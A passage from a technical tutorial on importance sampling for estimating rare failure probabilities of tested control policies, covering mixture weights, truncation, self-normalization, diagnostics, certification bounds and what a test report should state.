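where $\alpha_j$ is the share of draws from component $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance per draw if the tester used only that component. The mixture thus does at least as well as the best component would on its own share of the draws, and the tester need not know which one that is. For the nearly perfect exponential, this brings the relative variance back from 0.12 to about 0.011.

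With 20 components in equal shares, the bound allows up to 20 times the variance of using only the best component. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes equal shares as the safest choice in the worst case but conservative with many components, so He and Owen optimize the shares instead.

A tester who samples in rounds also has to combine the rounds' estimates. Owen warns against weighting each round by the inverse of its estimated variance, because the estimated variance is usually correlated with the estimate. A round that misses the large importance weights has a low estimate and a low apparent variance, so it would count the most. Owen suggests giving round $k$ a weight proportional to $\sqrt k$. If the variance stays constant from round to round, or falls as a power of $k$ no faster than $1/k$, the combined estimate's variance is at most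 12.5 percent higher than with the best possible weights.

### Truncation and self-normalization

Truncation replaces each weight by $\min(w, \tau)$ for some limit $\tau$. Since the losses are never negative, truncating a failure's weight lowers the estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a rule due to Ionides that sets $\tau$ to $\sqrt N$ times the average weight. This rule guarantees a finite variance, but Vehtari et al. find that it biases both the estimate and its error estimate. Their method reduces the bias by replacing the largest weights with values from a curve fitted to the tail.

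In the two-sided example with $N(4,1)$, a limit of 100 reduces the weight of each failure on the left to 100, from an average of 50 billion. The variance per draw falls from 4.4 million to below $10^{-8}$, but the expected value falls to half the true probability, whereas the untruncated estimator is right on average. For a safety estimate, where understating the risk is the worse error, a defensive mixture is the better way to limit the weights because it adds no bias.

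The floor on self-normalized estimates mentioned earlier comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz argument. For a failure probability, the variance per draw cannot fall below

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_p|L-\mu|\big)^2 = \big(2\mu(1-\mu)\big)^2 ,$$

which is about $4\mu^2$ for a rare failure. Ordinary weights have no such floor. In practice the gap can be much wider. Hesterberg estimated a probability of 1 percent, that a standard normal exceeds 2.326, from 40 draws. The table gives the mean squared error in squared percentage points. Plain Monte Carlo has an error of 2.475.

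| Proposal | Ordinary weights | Self-normalized weights |
|---|---|---|
| $N(2.326,1)$ | 0.068 | 4.14 |
| 90 percent $N(2.326,1)$, 10 percent base | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| Half $N(2.326,1)$, half base | 0.13 | 0.16 |

With the unmixed proposal, self-normalization did worse than using no importance sampling. The sum of the weights depends mostly on a few draws far from the tail, and an error in that sum rescales the whole estimate.

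Testers still need self-normalization when they know a density only up to a constant. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) shows how to get below the variance floor with two samplers. To estimate a failure probability, let $A$ be the average weight of failures in a sample aimed at failures, counting passes as zero, and let $B$ be the average weight of passes in a sample aimed at passes. Both contain the same unknown constant, so it cancels from the estimate $A/(A+B)$. If both samplers are perfect, the variance is zero. But when failures are rare, the sampler aimed at passes has to match nearly the whole base distribution.

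### Plain runs and known failures

The final estimate can include plain Monte Carlo runs as the base component of a mixture. The failures in these runs also test the proposal directly. For each one, the tester computes the weight $p/q$ it would have had as a draw from the proposal. If that weight exceeds $N\hat\mu$, where $N$ is the number of draws in the importance-sampling test, one such failure would have added more than the whole current estimate, so the test probably could not have drawn it. Because plain failures occur in their natural proportions, the fraction with such weights estimates the share of the failure probability that the proposal misses. If three of twelve failures have weights above the limit, the proposal is probably missing about a quarter of the failure probability.

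The same calculation works for failures from debugging, incident reports or earlier versions of the policy, provided the current policy still fails in those scenarios. These failures don't occur in their natural proportions, so they can't be used to measure how much failure probability the estimate is missing, but even one can show that some is missing. In the two-sided example, a failure at $-4.2$ has a weight of about 60 billion under $N(4,1)$, compared with an $N\hat\mu$ of 0.3 for 10,000 draws. The check takes only one density calculation per failure, so there is little reason to skip it.

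### Checking the sample

The effective sample size should describe the estimate that the tester wants. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, suggest including the loss in the usual formula:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_iL_i\big)^2}{\sum_i (w_iL_i)^2} .$$

For a yes-or-no failure, this is the effective sample size of the failing runs. The estimated relative error, based on the usual standard error, is exactly $\sqrt{1/N_{\text{eff}} - 1/N}$. An effective sample size of 100 therefore means an apparent relative error of at most 10 percent, much like 100 failures in a plain test. The tester should also check the largest single term, because the standard error is unreliable if one run supplies, for example, 40 percent of the total.

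The more common version leaves out $L_i$ and uses the weights of all runs. For rare failures, it can score a worse proposal above a better one. Plain Monte Carlo gets the maximum score, $N$, because its weights are all 1. Elvira and colleagues use this case to show that the score can stay perfect while the relative error grows without limit. For failures above 4, $N(4,1)$ scores only about 10 in a typical sample of 10,000 draws, yet its estimate has an error of about 2 percent. The huge weights that lower the score all belong to runs that pass, so they don't affect the estimate. The formula also cannot fall below 1, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance.

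A low effective sample size over all runs can still be a sign that the proposal wastes runs. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task project takes more than 70 days. A proposal that quadrupled the mean length of every task had an effective sample size of 4.9 over all 10,000 runs, and one draw held 43 percent of the total weight. Owen then changed the mean lengths of only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was about 7,470 and the relative error was about 1 percent.

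Vehtari and colleagues examine the shape of the weights' tail. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, 300 of them for a sample of 10,000. Above a cutoff $u$, this distribution has

$$P(w > u+y \mid w > u) = \Big(1+\frac{ky}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/k},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ the heaviness of the tail. The variance is finite if $k$ is below 1/2, and the mean is finite if $k$ is below 1. In their simulations, estimates remained usable up to an estimated $k$ of about 0.7 and became unreliable above it.

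"Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" also recommends a version of the diagnostic for the specific quantity being estimated, but it replaces $wL$ with $w\sqrt{1+L^2}$ when the loss can be zero. If the loss is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, a passing run keeps its full weight and a failing run counts only about 1.4 times its weight, so passing runs can still dominate the fit. For a rare failure, it makes more sense to fit the tail to the failing runs alone, although the 0.7 limit comes from simulations that did not do this.

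### Repeating the test and making it easier

Repeating only the final sample shows whether occasional large weights move the estimate, but it can't expose a gap in the proposal, because every repetition has the same gap. The tester should also repeat the fitting from different random starts, and compare the proposals as well as the estimates. Owen gives an example with two independent standard normal inputs, in which a failure occurs if the larger exceeds 6. The cross-entropy fit moves towards one input or the other and finds about half of the failure probability. If two fits move towards different inputs, their estimates could agree closely and both be wrong. But a typical failure from one has a weight of about 66 million under the other's proposal, so comparing the proposals would reveal the gap.

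Another check uses a failure threshold low enough for plain Monte Carlo to give a reliable estimate. The tester fits a proposal for that threshold by the same method and compares its estimate with the plain Monte Carlo one. This check needs a graded loss and works only if the easier failures include milder forms of every serious one. If left gusts cause no wobble until the drone tips over, the check won't reveal that the method misses them.

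The table applies these checks to 10,000 draws from $N(4,1)$ when the policy fails on both sides.

| Check | Result | Reveals the missed half? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size of failing runs | about 1,800 | no |
| Tail fit to the failing runs' weights | weights have a low upper limit | no |
| Ten repetitions of the final sample | all near $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | no |
| Same method for $\lvert X\rvert > 3$, using $N(3,1)$ | half of the plain estimate from 37,000 runs | yes |
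| Weight of one known failure on the left | tens of billions | yes |
| 100,000 plain runs | at least one failure on the left | in 96 percent of tests |

The checks that work all use information from outside the sample. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks based on the sample alone fail more generally. If the proposal covers only one of two failure regions in an example like this, then with high probability the estimate settles on that region's probability and the apparent relative error is small. In the paper's two-dimensional test, a cross-entropy fit with a single normal distribution gave about half the true value, with an apparent relative error mostly below 5 percent.

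The final estimate should come from fresh draws made after the tester has fixed the proposal and the number of runs. Hesterberg notes that choosing a proposal to minimize the variance estimated from a sample introduces bias. In the extreme case, the proposal with the lowest estimated variance puts all its probability on the scenarios already in that sample. Picking the proposal with the smallest apparent error, or stopping as soon as the error looks small, favours samples that missed the large weights.

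### What a formal guarantee requires

Without assumptions about where failures lie, $N$ draws from any proposal cannot certify a failure probability much below $3/N$. If we divide the base distribution into regions of probability $3/N$ each, the proposal's probabilities for these regions add up to at most 1, so at least one region gets no more than $3/N$. All $N$ draws miss that region at least about 5 percent of the time. If the policy always failed there and nowhere else, a test that missed the region would look the same as a test of a policy that never fails.

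*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* gives a bound that makes no such assumptions. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a controlled system should meet its specification, and the aim is to bound the probability that it doesn't. The draws must be independent and come from a fixed proposal. The tester must be able to compute both densities, and no weight may exceed a known cap $W$, which a defensive mixture provides. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

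$$\mu \;\le\; \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound holds for any finite $N$ and remains valid even if the proposal has missed a whole failure region.

That protection loosens the bound through its last term, which at 95 percent confidence is about $8.6W/N$ for $N$ draws and a cap of $W$. With 10,000 draws and a cap of 10, the bound therefore cannot be below 0.0086, whereas a plain test of the same length with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.0003. By a rough calculation, with a cap of 2, importance sampling gives a tighter bound only if a plain test of the same length would contain more than about 100 failures.

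The paper's two tests are in that range. They simulated a car braking behind another, with a failure probability of 0.00845, and a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and a $\beta$ of one in a million, the bound for the quadrotor was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain Monte Carlo and a true value of about 0.0137. This is a real gain in precision, but for a failure that happens more than once in 100 runs.

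Arief and colleagues can certify much smaller probabilities because they assume that if the policy fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario where all the inputs are at least as extreme. Under this assumption, if a drone flies safely with a gust of 2 and a payload of 3, it is also safe with any weaker gust and lighter payload. Each passing run therefore clears a box of scenarios, and all the failures must lie outside these boxes.

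Their method has two stages:

1. Run the policy in a first set of scenarios, and train a neural network to separate passes from failures. Tighten the network's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the cleared boxes.
2. Find the most likely scenario in each part of the region labelled dangerous, place one proposal at each, and estimate the base probability of that whole region by importance sampling.

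The dangerous region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on $\mu$. The second stage needs no further runs of the policy, because the network classifies each draw as inside or outside the region. A poor network loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The probability that the estimate falls below $\mu$ by more than a chosen margin is at most a chosen small value. Under the paper's conditions, the number of samples needed for this grows only as a power of $\log(1/\mu)$.

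In the two-dimensional test, with 30,000 samples in total, the bounds contained the true probability at every threshold, including one where it was $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$. Using the boxes without the network gave upper bounds up to 100 times looser.

The guarantee also requires a known base distribution whose tails are not heavy, and an outcome that depends only on the scenario. The assumption about shape is the hardest to defend for a trained policy. The drone described earlier violates it because it fails only in gusts near its natural frequency. One pass in a scenario more extreme than a known failure is enough to refute the assumption, but test data can't confirm it.

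### Errors in the base distribution

Every method so far takes the base distribution $p$ as given. If a class of scenarios is three times as common in use as it is under $p$, the estimate of that class's contribution will be about a third of its true value, however many samples the tester draws. In the earlier two-class example, risky scenarios made up 1 percent of scenarios and the failure probability was 0.000499. If their true share is 3 percent, the failure probability is about 0.0013, which is 2.6 times as high.

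The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to the tails of $p$. If the standard deviation of the gusts is 1.1 instead of 1, a gust is 4.4 times as likely to exceed 4 and 25 times as likely to exceed 6. Few data sets on wind or traffic can rule out a 10 percent error in the spread of each input. The frequencies of rare classes are no easier to estimate. If a road marking appears four times in the driving logs, its estimated frequency has a relative error of about 50 percent, and so does its estimated contribution to the crash rate.

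A revised base distribution $p'$ need not mean a new test. If the tester has stored each scenario $X_i$ with its loss and its proposal density, the new estimate is

$$\hat\mu' = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p'(X_i)}{q(X_i)}\,L(X_i).$$

The tester can try many versions of $p'$ without running the policy again, and report the range of estimates. With 10,000 stored draws from $N(4,1)$, the estimated probability of failures above 4 under the wider gusts has a relative error of about 2 percent, as good as before.

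Reweighting fails when scenarios that the proposal hardly sampled become common under the revision. For example, if the policy fails under strong gusts in either direction and the revised gusts are centred on $-1$, the true failure probability is 0.00135, almost all of it from negative gusts. The same stored draws give $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, nearly 5,000 times too low, yet the apparent error is again about 2 percent. Reweighting can also fail when the revised distribution is too wide for the proposal. With the proposal $N(4,1)$, the estimate's variance becomes infinite once the gusts' standard deviation reaches about 1.41.

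A low effective sample size among the failing runs, recomputed with the new weights, indicates that the weights have become too uneven, but it cannot reveal new failures that the proposal misses. Drawing some runs from a deliberately broad distribution makes the stored runs more reusable. Reweighting cannot add a feature that the simulator never varied, such as snow, or replace new runs after the developer retrains the policy.

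### What a report should state

Readers cannot judge an importance-sampling estimate from the number and its standard error. They also need the full cost. In the driving test by O'Kelly and colleagues, fitting the proposal took five times as many runs as the estimate. A report should state:

- the version of the policy, the definition of failure and, for VaR or CVaR, the tail fraction
- the base distribution, the data behind it, and the estimate under at least one plausible alternative
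- the proposal, the share of base draws, the formula for the weights, and any truncation or self-normalization
- the runs spent on pilots, fitting, abandoned proposals and the final sample, and the relative error that plain Monte Carlo would have reached with the same total
- the number of failures of each kind, how much each kind contributes to the estimate, and the largest contribution from a single run
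- the standard error and the effective sample size of the failing runs, and whether the final sample was fresh
- the number of runs drawn from the base distribution, the failures among them, and the upper bound they give on failures that the proposal does not cover
- the weights of known failures under the proposal, and the results of repeated fits and easier thresholds, including any that disagreed with the final estimate
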